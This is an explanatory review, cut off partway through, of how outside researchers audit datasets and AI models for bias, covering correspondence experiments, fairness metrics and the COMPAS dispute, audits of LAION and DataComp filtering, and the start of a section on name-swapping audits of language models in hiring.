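# Bias audits of datasets and AI models by outside researchers: methods, incentives and effects

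## What is an outside bias audit, and what does it measure?

An outside bias audit tests whether a dataset or AI model treats groups of people differently, and is run by people who neither build nor operate the system. The groups usually differ by a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability that is a legally or morally suspect basis for unequal treatment. Academics, journalists, campaign groups, regulators and consultancies run these audits. They have tested face-analysis software (as in Gender Shades, a well-known 2018 audit), scores that courts use to predict reoffending, hiring tools and language models. The method comes from earlier experiments in which social scientists sent matched pairs of people to look for housing or apply for jobs.

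### Who audits, and what they examine

People use the word "audit" for almost any empirical study of an algorithm. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, law firms and others, and settled on a stricter definition. They define an audit as an independent assessment that measures a specific, named target against expectations the auditor has stated, with the aim of holding someone to account. These expectations can range from a list of ethical principles to a numerical threshold, but without them a system cannot pass or fail. By this definition, a paper that proposes a new fairness metric and tries it on a toy model is not an audit.

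Auditors vary in how independent they are of the company whose system they audit. A company's own staff can audit its product if they work separately from the engineers who made it. A contractor comes from another firm, but the company usually chooses and pays that firm. An uninvited outsider has no agreement with the company. Birhane and colleagues class hired firms as internal auditors because they have a contract with the company, and they include the "independent auditors" of the European Union's Digital Services Act. Contractors' work is still an outside audit in the plain sense, since they are not part of the team that built the system, but their incentives differ from those of uninvited auditors. Contractors typically check compliance and try to limit the client's liability. Uninvited auditors pick their own targets, on behalf of the people they think a system may harm. They usually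 work with black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but see no code or training data.

Audits also differ in what they examine. A dataset audit looks at the data that developers use to train or test a model, including who appears in it, how the labels describe them and what they are associated with. It can find a likely cause of bias before anyone deploys the model, but it cannot establish that a given product behaves badly. An output audit compares the model's results between groups, which measures behaviour directly but often leaves the cause unknown. Most companies do not disclose their training data, so dataset auditors often study open datasets and try to generalise to the industry without knowing whether the undisclosed data is similar.

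### From housing testers to online platforms

Bias auditing took its methods more from American civil-rights research than from accountancy. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace it to the 1940s and 1950s, when civic groups and researchers worked together to survey communities and document discrimination that no statute yet prohibited. In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large in-person tests. A Black tester and a white tester with equivalent stories each looked for a home, and a consistent difference in how agents and landlords treated them pointed to race as the cause. The tests found discrimination across the country and influenced federal policy.

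Economists have strongly criticized the use of paired testers. Two people never match in every respect an employer might care about. The testers also know the purpose of the study and may unintentionally behave in ways that produce the expected result. Because testers are expensive, a study can include only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair can largely determine the result.

A correspondence experiment avoids most of this by sending written applications instead of people. The researcher submits applications that are equivalent except for a cue to a protected attribute, such as a name. British researchers had used this method since about 1970, but later auditors most readily cite an American study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented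 résumés. Most advertisements received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. The researchers randomly gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington. They took the names from birth records and then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Jerome and Maurice, which were distinctively African-American in the records but which many people did not associate with African Americans.

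Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American names. Because the names were randomly assigned, only they can explain the gap. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

The design has limits, and AI audits have inherited several of them. It measures callbacks, which may not lead to job offers. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 hiring audits, only 13 of which followed applicants through to an offer, and the review found substantial further discrimination after the callback. A name may also suggest social class as well as race, although Bertrand and Mullainathan found little sign that this drove their result. In their experiment, 83% of the advertisements produced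 no callback for any applicant, so the method is far better at estimating discrimination across a labour market than at identifying the employers responsible.

By the early 2010s researchers were applying the same idea to software. An early example is Latanya Sweeney's 2013 test of Google advertisements. According to course slides from Penn HCI, a group at the University of Pennsylvania, the advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, then made the general case for auditing online platforms. They began with SABRE, an airline reservation system whose owner, American Airlines, arranged the search results to favour its own flights. In 1984 US regulators ordered reservation systems to disclose their sorting criteria. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that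 disclosure would be enough for a modern platform, where discrimination can arise from the code and its data together and not be visible in any single line of code.

Only one of the five designs they described involves reading the code. In the others, the researcher surveys users about what they see, collects results with an automated script, creates false accounts ("sock puppets") that differ in a chosen trait, or recruits many real people to carry out set tasks and send back the results. They thought the last design was the most promising, partly because using a script to pose as a user risked breaking US computer-misuse law, while paying real people probably did not.

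Audits changed in two ways when they moved to online platforms. Housing tests in the 1970s estimated how common discrimination was among landlords as a group, whereas an audit of Google's search engine tests one company's product. That company can fix a problem the audit finds, but it also has a strong incentive to dispute the finding. The type of comparison often changed too. A correspondence experiment holds everything fixed except the cue, so it detects what American law calls disparate treatment. Many audits of algorithms instead compare how groups of real people fare, without matching them on other characteristics. This is closer to disparate impact, which means unequal results from a process that may never look at race or sex. As Vecchione and colleagues point out, the results then depend on which population the auditor tested, and a critic can always propose some other difference between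 the groups to explain them.

### Turning outcomes into a disparity

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in outcomes or error rates, and auditors can compute it in more than one way from the same records. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups in the average decision or score they receive. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. In the résumé experiment, the callback rates were 6.45% and 9.65%, so the gap is 3.2 percentage points and the ratio is 0.67. The gap gives the number of callbacks lost per hundred applications, and the ratio compares the two groups' chances. When selection is rare, a small gap can correspond to a large relative difference.

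The usual threshold for the ratio is the four-fifths rule, which treats a group's rate below 80% of the most favoured group's as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from US employment law and has become a general convention in fairness research, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). Its legal footing is now weak. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice within the US Justice Department, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil-rights law. The law firm NT Lakis reports that references to the guidelines were removed from federal hiring regulations on 31 July. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind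 the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. New York City's audit law for hiring software still relies on the ratio.

A fixed threshold is also unreliable for very small and very large samples. Suppose an employer hires four of ten men and three of ten women. The ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.75, so the employer fails, but hiring one more woman would raise the ratio to 1. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that such thresholds raise false alarms in small groups, especially intersectional subgroups (groups defined by two or more attributes together, such as older Black women), and miss real disparities in large ones. Ferrara proposes a statistical test that adapts to the size of the group and identifies cases with too little data to decide. This seems clearly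 right, and it adds little work for an auditor.

Neither the gap nor the ratio measures whether the decisions were correct. When later events reveal the right answer, an auditor can compare error rates across groups instead. For a tool that flags people as likely to reoffend, the false positive rate is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool flagged. The false negative rate is the share of people who do reoffend whom it failed to flag. A further measure, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend.

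The choice of starting point matters. In a hypothetical example with two groups of 100 people, 50 people in group A and 20 in group B reoffend. The tool flags 60 people in A and 20 in B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People flagged | 60 | 20 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 36 | 12 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 24 | 8 |
| Share of flags that are right | 36 of 60 = 60% | 12 of 20 = 60% |
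| False positive rate | 24 of 50 = 48% | 8 of 80 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 14 of 50 = 28% | 8 of 20 = 40% |

A flag is right 60% of the time in both groups, so a judge who reads the flags has no reason to complain of bias. But a person who will never reoffend has a 48% chance of being wrongly flagged in group A and a 10% chance in group B. Overall, 60% of group A and 20% of group B are flagged, a demographic parity gap of 40 points. If not being flagged is the favourable outcome, 40% of A and 80% of B receive it, so the impact ratio is 0.5.

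### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica found almost exactly this pattern in real data (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). COMPAS, sold by Northpointe and used in many American courts, scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend from 1 to 10. Through a public records request, ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to court and jail records. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated any score above "low" as a flag. The error analysis covered 7,214 defendants. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those who did, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

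Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company argued that the Black and white defendants its tool flagged reoffended at similar rates. ProPublica's own tables support this, with rates of 63% for flagged Black defendants and 59% for flagged white defendants. ProPublica replied that this was the view of the tool's customers, mainly judges, and that the results looked very different to defendants whom the tool had wrongly classed as future criminals.

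Some critics faulted ProPublica's technique, but addressing their objections does not remove the imbalance in error rates it found. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a processing error that had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the share of flags that are correct, which was Northpointe's measure, but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates that ProPublica used. Other critics thought the cut-off for flagging a defendant was too low. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, tried a higher cut-off and found that a significant imbalance in error rates remained.

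Chouldechova also explained how both sides could be right. Write p for a group's base rate, the fraction who reoffend, PPV for the share of flags that are right, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. The tool correctly flags a fraction p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Divide the wrong flags by the fraction who do not reoffend, 1 − p, and the result is

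FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A in the example, this gives 1 × 0.667 × 0.72 = 0.48, and for group B, 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.60 = 0.10. If PPV is the same in both groups but p differs, FPR and FNR cannot both be the same. In the Broward County data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so if a score had the same PPV for both groups, its FPR, FNR or both had to differ between them.

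The error rates can be made equal, but then a flag is more reliable in one group than in the other. If group A had group B's error rates, 10% and 40%, the tool would flag 30 of A's reoffenders and 5 of its non-reoffenders. A flag would then be right 86% of the time in A but only 60% of the time in B. Anyone who knew this would have good reason to read the same flag differently depending on the person's group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) raises this objection to giving up this kind of reliability.

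The theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues covers scores as well as yes-or-no flags. If a score is calibrated in each group, three in ten of the people who receive a score of 0.3 reoffend, and the average score in each group equals that group's base rate p. If reoffenders also average the same score x in both groups, and non-reoffenders average the same score y, then p = p·x + (1 − p)·y in each group, which rearranges to p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. Two different values of p can satisfy this only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means perfect prediction. So the three conditions can hold together only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can hold approximately only when the data come close to one of those two cases.

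Demographic parity does not resolve the conflict between fairness criteria. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that when base rates differ, a score with the same distribution in both groups cannot also be calibrated, and can have equal error rates only if it carries no information about the outcome. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches the second result by another route, concluding that requiring both demographic parity and equal error rates amounts to selecting at random. Smola and Smola note that researchers on educational and employment tests ran into the same conflict in the 1960s and 1970s.

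These theorems show that some imbalance must exist, but not whether a gap of 45% against 23% is acceptable or whether a court should use the tool. They also take the base rates as given. In Broward County, "reoffending" meant a new arrest. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the recorded rates will differ by more than the conduct does, and even a score perfectly calibrated to arrests can pass that distortion on.

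### Choosing a measure

An auditor cannot ask for everything, so the choice of measure has to depend on how the decision affects people. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing policy where a flag brings the maximum penalty and no flag brings the minimum. The average extra penalty for non-reoffenders in one group is then the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. In the worked example, if a flag means six months in custody and no flag means none, people in group A who would not have reoffended serve on average 2.3 months more than their counterparts in group B. This is a strong argument for ProPublica's measure when the score decides detention. The argument is much weaker when a flag brings help, such as a place on a support programme, because the error to worry about is then failing to flag someone who needed the help.

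*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) generalises this reasoning. Equal false positive rates suit a detention decision, because each false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended. Equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that only triggers further checks, and calibration may matter most for a clinical score that a physician compares with a single threshold. One can dispute these pairings, but each comes with a reason that critics can examine.

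Reporting several measures at once is sensible, and *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* recommends it because a single metric hides the trade-off. Auditors must still choose which measures matter. Smola and Smola prove that whenever two groups' data differ at all, a system can satisfy every item on a finite checklist of fairness criteria and still violate some further criterion. Many of those further criteria would concern differences nobody minds, so the theorem does not prove that every system is unjust. It does mean that "we found no bias" is meaningless unless the auditor states which measure was used, which groups were compared, and why a gap on that measure would wrong someone.

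## How do outsiders audit a dataset?

An auditor first obtains the dataset or a sample of it, then labels the people in it, counts them, measures which words appear with which groups, and examines what the dataset's makers labelled and what they filtered out. The auditor also has to check these labels against human judgement, because software produces nearly all of them at web scale. A dataset makes no decisions, so the auditor has no selection rates or error rates to compare.

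Several of the most detailed audits concern LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million images with captions. A German schoolteacher founded LAION, a non-profit, in 2021 (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026, *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*). LAION built the collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The captions are alt-text, the short descriptions that website owners attach to images for screen readers and search engines. Developers have used LAION data to train versions of CLIP, which scores how well a caption matches an image, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text.

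### Getting hold of the data

LAION publishes links to images, not the images, and some links stop working over time. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) uses a copy downloaded in September 2022, which contains 375.7 million image-text pairs, about 91% of the original. Anyone who repeats the audit with a later download will have a somewhat different dataset.

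Size is a bigger obstacle. LAION-2B-en, a successor with 2.3 billion English pairs, takes 6.2 terabytes to download. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) therefore sampled 100,000 captions from each of the 160 files that make up the two datasets, or 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. Samples this large are ample for estimating how common something is, but much less reliable for showing that something is missing.

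Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with text in *FineWeb-CLaR*. They studied FineWeb and its multilingual sequel, which together hold 30.9 billion web documents for training language models. They sorted documents by region and cultural topic, and counted a combination as covered if it had at least 50 documents. Early versions of the analysis used a subset with about a fiftieth of the English text, and the whole Caribbean seemed to be missing. In the full data, all 266 combinations were covered. Even then, they could assign a region to only 25.6% of documents, because they relied on web addresses, many of which, such as those ending in .com, don't indicate a country.

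### Labelling people, and checking the labels

The easiest way to find a group is to search the text for words that name it, but this works better for some groups than others. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) had to drop "white" and "black" from their search of another image dataset because those words mostly described clothes in the captions. Taylor and colleagues add that caption writers may not identify white people as white, in which case a word search undercounts them.

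The alternative is to label the images, as Girrbach and colleagues did for all of LAION-400M. An object-detection model first drew a box around each person it detected, producing 276.8 million boxes. A human checker reviewed 200 images and judged the boxes correct in 82.5% of them. In another 10%, a box surrounded something that was not a person, and in 7.5% the model missed someone. The team then discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size the software's gender labels no longer reliably matched people's. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

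To label gender, the team had three models that can interpret images sort a sample of 3 million boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". They kept 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which the three models had agreed on, and used them to train a smaller classifier that labelled the rest. For race and ethnicity they used seven categories: Black, East Asian, Hispanic, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. They searched captions for related words and countries, sampled a million boxes per category, and trained a second classifier on boxes where all three models agreed. Finally, another model wrote a description of each person.

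The gender classifier scored 97.2% on boxes held back for testing, and the race classifier 87.4%. But the test labels came from the same three models, so these scores mostly show that the classifiers had learned to copy them. A comparison with people is more informative, and auditors usually report it as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

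In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two annotators whether they would remove sentences from training data. The annotators agreed 85% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement.

For LAION-400M, two annotators labelled 648 images. On race and ethnicity, the classifier agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.638 between the classifier and an annotator and 0.654 between the two annotators. Much of the disagreement was over whether someone was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, or whether they were East Asian or Southeast Asian. On gender, the classifier and the annotators never disagreed about whether someone was male or female, but they sometimes disagreed about whether an image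 was clear enough to label. This agreement is about as good as anyone could expect, though there were only two annotators. Girrbach and colleagues note that choosing the images by the classifier's own labels made agreement higher than in other studies.

Other audits rest on weaker labels. When Al Ghussin and colleagues had two people assign 100 topics to cultural categories, agreement between the two was low (kappa 0.25), and agreement between the software and the people's agreed labels was lower still (kappa 0.13 to 0.15). They rightly call their results by category exploratory. A better classifier will not help much if people cannot agree on what belongs in a category.

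### Counting groups and measuring associations

Once the labels exist, auditors can simply count them. In LAION-400M, about 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women, with the rest mixed or unclear. White people account for about 28% of boxes, roughly four times as many as Black people, the next-largest group. More than half of the boxes have no clear cue to race. In text, *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that men outnumber women both in a small research corpus and in a reconstruction of the data behind BERT, an early language model.

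The auditor has to say which standard applies to counts like these. A developer might want equal shares, or shares that match the population of one country or of the world, and the 28% would be judged differently under each standard.

Associations are easier to judge, because the dataset provides the baseline. The usual measure is lift, which is a group's share of the cases that involve a word divided by the group's share of all cases. Suppose a dataset pictures 10,000 people, 3,000 of them women, and the captions describe 50 people as nurses, 30 of them women. Women are 60% of the nurses and 30% of everyone, so the lift is 2. A lift of 1 would mean no association. Some auditors subtract 1 from the lift and report a relative change, here +100%. Others take the logarithm of the lift, which gives pointwise mutual information (PMI). In base 2, the PMI here is 1, and 0 would mean no association.

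Girrbach and colleagues applied this to images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, such as "thief", "terrorist" and "arrest". Men appeared 57% more often than expected from their overall share. Black people appeared 51% more often and Middle Eastern people 206% more often, a lift of about 3. White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often. The general tone of captions followed a similar pattern. Among non-neutral captions, 40% of those for images of Middle Eastern people were negative, the highest share of any racial group. The share was 33% for men and 21% for women.

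Lift is easy to misread, partly because it is a ratio and doesn't show the number of cases. In a dataset that Taylor and colleagues studied, the words "white" and "Latino" had the same PMI, but one appeared in 9,617 captions and the other in 26. The maximum possible lift also falls as a group's share of the dataset grows. A group that makes up 60% of a dataset cannot have a lift above 1.67, while a group that makes up 2% can reach 50. Group size may therefore explain some of the difference between the figures for men and for Middle Eastern people.

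The crime result is also limited because a caption describes a whole image, not a particular person. A photograph captioned with "arrest" may show a police officer, a lawyer or a victim. The word list also includes "battery", which can mean a crime or an electrical part. The audit therefore shows that images of these groups appear unusually often with crime-related words, but not how often the captions accuse the people pictured. That association may still be enough to predict what a model will learn, since the model receives the same images and captions with no note of who did what.

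### Hateful captions in LAION

Birhane and colleagues looked for hateful text by running their sampled captions through pysentimiento, an open-source language tool whose hate-speech component detects misogyny and racism. It gives each caption three probabilities: that the caption is hateful, that it targets a specific group or person, and that it is aggressive. A caption failed if any of the three exceeded 0.5. In LAION-400M, 0.298% of captions failed, compared with 0.344% in LAION-2B-en.

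They summarise this as a rise of nearly 12% with scale. This is a relative increase in a small rate, so it does not mean that a further 12% of captions are hateful. To be cautious, they compared the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the smaller dataset (0.304%) with the lower end for the larger one (0.341%). The central estimates differ by about 15%, or 46 more captions in every 100,000. Because LAION-2B-en is so large, its estimated rate implies at least 7.9 million such captions, compared with at most 7.1 million if extrapolated from LAION-400M.

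LAION-2B-en had the higher rate at every cut-off, and the difference looks reliable. It is much less certain that scale caused it, because two datasets provide only one comparison. LAION had also loosened its quality filter in the meantime, lowering the required match between image and caption from 0.30 to 0.28, and Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation. The detector's scores are also debatable. For example, it gave a 0.90 probability of hate to a caption complaining that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which many readers would call partisan and not hateful. Such errors probably occur in both datasets, so they distort the estimated rates more than the comparison between them.

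The same audit examined one of LAION's own labels, a score for whether each image is "not safe for work". LAION's classifier computed this score from the image alone. Among the image-caption pairs that it rated safe, 0.24% had a caption that was probably hateful, and some of the worst captions accompanied inoffensive pictures. Users who relied on the label to filter the dataset would have kept these pairs.

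### Who the filters remove

Dataset makers discard most of what they collect, and an auditor who has the data from before and after filtering can see which groups of people are removed. Hong and colleagues audited DataComp this way. DataComp is a research benchmark with a raw pool of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. Its standard filter uses OpenAI's CLIP model to score how closely each caption matches its image, and keeps the top 30%. Hong and colleagues applied the filter to a smaller version of the pool with 12.8 million pairs, which left 3.84 million, and compared the pass rates of different groups.

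Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed the filter much less often than captions naming other identities. Hong and colleagues also ran Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 images and examined the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. The software labelled 42.1% more faces male than female before filtering, and 63.9% more after. They call this exclusion amplification, meaning that an already under-represented group is removed at a higher rate. A second labelling method gave a smaller gap in the same direction, with 28% of male-labelled and 25% of female-labelled images passing.

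Some results don't fit that pattern. Among faces that the software judged to be under 20, girls passed more often than boys, while older women passed less often than older men. The filter removed images labelled Asian at the highest rate and images labelled Black at the lowest, with White and Latino in between. The clearest skew was in language. The filter passed 48% of English captions, compared with 30% of all pairs, which is unsurprising because OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions. Hong and colleagues caution that some groups' images may come from websites with better alt-text. If so, the filtered dataset would still be skewed, but the remedy would be different.

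A second filter, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, can skew a dataset differently. Taylor and colleagues audited this model, which scores how attractive an image is. Researchers commonly keep images that score 6.5 or more, which reduces a set of 1.2 billion images to about 625,000. Images whose captions mentioned women were more likely than chance to be kept, and those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. The remaining captions included 15,706 that mentioned women, 102 with the word "gay" and 9 with "transgender". Taylor and colleagues compare the result to the male gaze in Western art, where women appear often because others enjoy looking at them, and do not treat it as good news for women.

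Auditors can also test a filter directly by changing one feature of an image and scoring it again, but the result can depend heavily on which images they use. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) lightened and darkened the skin in images of faces and scored them with the same aesthetics predictor. The predictor strongly favoured darker skin on computer-generated faces. On 210 real photographs, the preference reversed and was less than a sixth as large, so an audit that used only generated faces would have reported a bias that real photographs do not show. The predictor mostly gave lower scores to any change from the original photograph, whether the skin was made lighter or darker.

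Filters for text have similar side effects. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters described in them. The filters reduced harmful content but also made vulnerable groups scarcer in the data. In a 2026 follow-up, Stranisci and colleagues ran four filters on sentences from Common Crawl. A blocklist of sexual terms caught 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It also caught 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. A list of slurs instead caught a smaller share of transgender mentions (3.5%) than of cisgender ones (5.7%).

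These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they show which groups each filter catches but not how likely an ordinary sentence about a transgender person is to be removed. The study's two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged text they read. The filters are probably too aggressive, but 88.5% is not their general error rate, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed among the 500 that the annotators read.

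### From skewed data to biased models

A skewed dataset matters most if models learn the skew. Girrbach and colleagues tested this for gender, using 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "client", that each appeared in at least 100 captions. For each word, they took the captions whose images showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They then measured how the word leaned in CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. CLIP represents words and images as lists of numbers, and the similarity of two lists indicates how closely the model associates them. The lean of a word is

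d = (average similarity to images of women − average similarity to images of men) / standard deviation across all the images

so a positive d means that the model associates the word more with women. The team plotted d against the share of women in the data and fitted a straight line. The line's R², the fraction of the variation in d that it accounts for, was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71, depending on which photographs stood for women and men. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, the team generated up to 100 usable pictures for each word and counted how many showed women. There R² was 0.63 and 0.64. From these results they conclude that a linear fit predicts 60 to 70% of the gender bias in the models.

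The fit shows that the words which lean female in the data are largely those that lean female in the model. It doesn't show that the data causes 60 to 70% of the bias. If a model exactly doubled every skew in its data, the points would still lie on a straight line and R² would be 1, even though the model had added half of the bias itself. The finding applies only to gender, as the results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired these words with people who were not white.

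This is strong evidence of a link, because it covers thousands of words and draws on the training data itself, whereas earlier studies relied on employment statistics. Results were also similar across 12 CLIP models. But this was not a causal experiment, because nobody changed the data and retrained the models. The direct count may partly reflect indirect associations. For example, "nurse" may often appear near other words that lean female, and a model could learn the association through those. Balancing the pictures of nurses would then leave some of the bias in place. The evidence for Stable Diffusion is somewhat weaker, because its developers trained it on parts of the larger LAION-5B, which Girrbach and colleagues assume has a similar mix.

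*CLIP the Bias* (2024) trained CLIP models on ordinary and on balanced data, and measured how much more strongly the models associated random images with "man" than with "woman". Balancing the data reduced the gap, but adding more data did not. The last data used in training had a heavy influence, even when it made up only 10% of the total. These results make it much more plausible that the correlation between bias in data and bias in models is causal, although the experiment measured a general lean towards "man" and not the gender lean of each word.

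*On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the hate audit, tested two CLIP models with the same architecture, one trained on LAION-400M and the other on LAION-2B-en. Each model was given 597 portraits and eight possible labels, including "human being", "gorilla" and "criminal". The LAION-400M model ranked "criminal" first for 14% of Black men, and the LAION-2B-en model did so for 77.4%. The increase is alarming, but hateful captions are only one of many differences between the datasets, and the result comes from a single architecture. Seven of the eight labels were offensive, so the percentages show how the models rank those labels, not how often a product would label someone a criminal.

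The link between bias in the data and bias in the model looks weaker outside image models. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined speech translation models, which must often choose a grammatical gender for a speaker. The masculine skew of the training data influenced them, but they did not simply give each term the gender it most often had in the data. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examined a language model trained on hospital notes and found that 21 of its 32 statistically significant associations between words and racial groups ran against the pattern in those notes. The paper concludes that the model generated most of this bias itself. However, ClinicalBERT's developers started from a model already trained on other text, which could be the source.

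Repairing text data has also had mixed results. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes a procedure that made a text dataset more balanced and less stereotyped, but language models fine-tuned on the result did not consistently do better on bias tests. Later stages of training further complicate the link between data and model bias. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia (2026) prompted OLMo 3, a fully open language model, to write stories about people in various jobs. When the prompt left the gender open, the characters were women more often than US employment figures would suggest, except in heavily male occupations. An auditor who knew only that men outnumber women in common training text would have guessed wrong. A dataset audit is a good guide to where gender bias will appear in image models, but for language models it provides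 hypotheses that auditors still have to test on the model.

### Contested labels, circular audits and closed data

Many people object to software that assigns a race or gender to strangers from their appearance. The labels can misgender people, and having only two gender categories leaves out anyone who is non-binary. Girrbach and colleagues accept these objections and agree that race is a social construct with unstable boundaries. They argue that auditors need to measure perceived appearance because models react to how people look. This is convincing for studying stereotypes, but it does not justify using the labels to say who the people in the images are or how many of them identify with a group. The labels could also help someone build surveillance tools, so the team releases the gender and race labels only on request and under terms of use.

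The charge of circularity is harder to answer, because an auditor who uses a biased classifier may blame the dataset for the classifier's bias. The race classifier for LAION-400M was trained on images whose captions contained particular country names and related words. If captions that name Middle Eastern countries often come from war reporting, the classifier could learn to treat uniforms and weapons as signs of a Middle Eastern person. It would then apply that label too often in violent images and exaggerate the association between Middle Eastern people and crime. People who checked the gender classifier found that it did sometimes rely on clothing when most of the person was hidden. The test of Stable Diffusion has a related weakness. One of the models that helped to label the dataset also classified the gender of the generated people, so shared errors could make the dataset and the generated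 images seem to match more closely than they do.

Agreement with people on 648 images is reassuring, but it is an average over the whole dataset, so errors could still cluster in the images behind a particular finding. To check for this directly, auditors could take a few hundred images with crime-related captions, hide the captions, and have several people label the images. This would take little work compared with annotating 200 million boxes, and auditors should do it for any association they intend to publicise.

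Labelling methods cannot help when the data is secret. Birhane and colleagues point out that outsiders could not examine the data behind OpenAI's DALL-E or Google's Imagen and Parti. Developers who were once open have also become more guarded. Stability AI disclosed that it had trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on LAION data, but for Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in 2024, it mentioned only "a wide variety of data", including synthetic and filtered public data. Taylor and colleagues suggest that scrutiny of LAION and of AI developers may have encouraged this secrecy. If so, auditing open datasets has a drawback, since the developers who disclose the most attract the most criticism. Auditing public filtering tools partly gets around the secrecy. Companies have used the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor to curate both internal and public datasets, so auditing it provides some evidence about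 data that outsiders cannot see.

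## How do outsiders audit a model's outputs?

Auditors can test a system with staged cases that differ only in a cue, such as the name on a job application or the accent in a recording, or they can study records of decisions it has already made about real people. If the system treats the staged cases differently, auditors can show that the cue caused the difference, but not how much it matters outside the test. Records of real decisions show what happened to people, though auditors usually can't be sure why.

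### Changing the name on an application

A correspondence experiment is easier to run on a language model than on an employer. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent most employers four different résumés, but a researcher can give a model every version of a single application and compare the answers. The researcher also controls everything the model reads.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) give a careful early example in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request. They kept the 801 applicants who had supplied both a résumé and a recorded video interview, and used software to transcribe the interviews. They removed the name, pronouns, title and college from each application, along with other hints such as mentions of a husband or wife.

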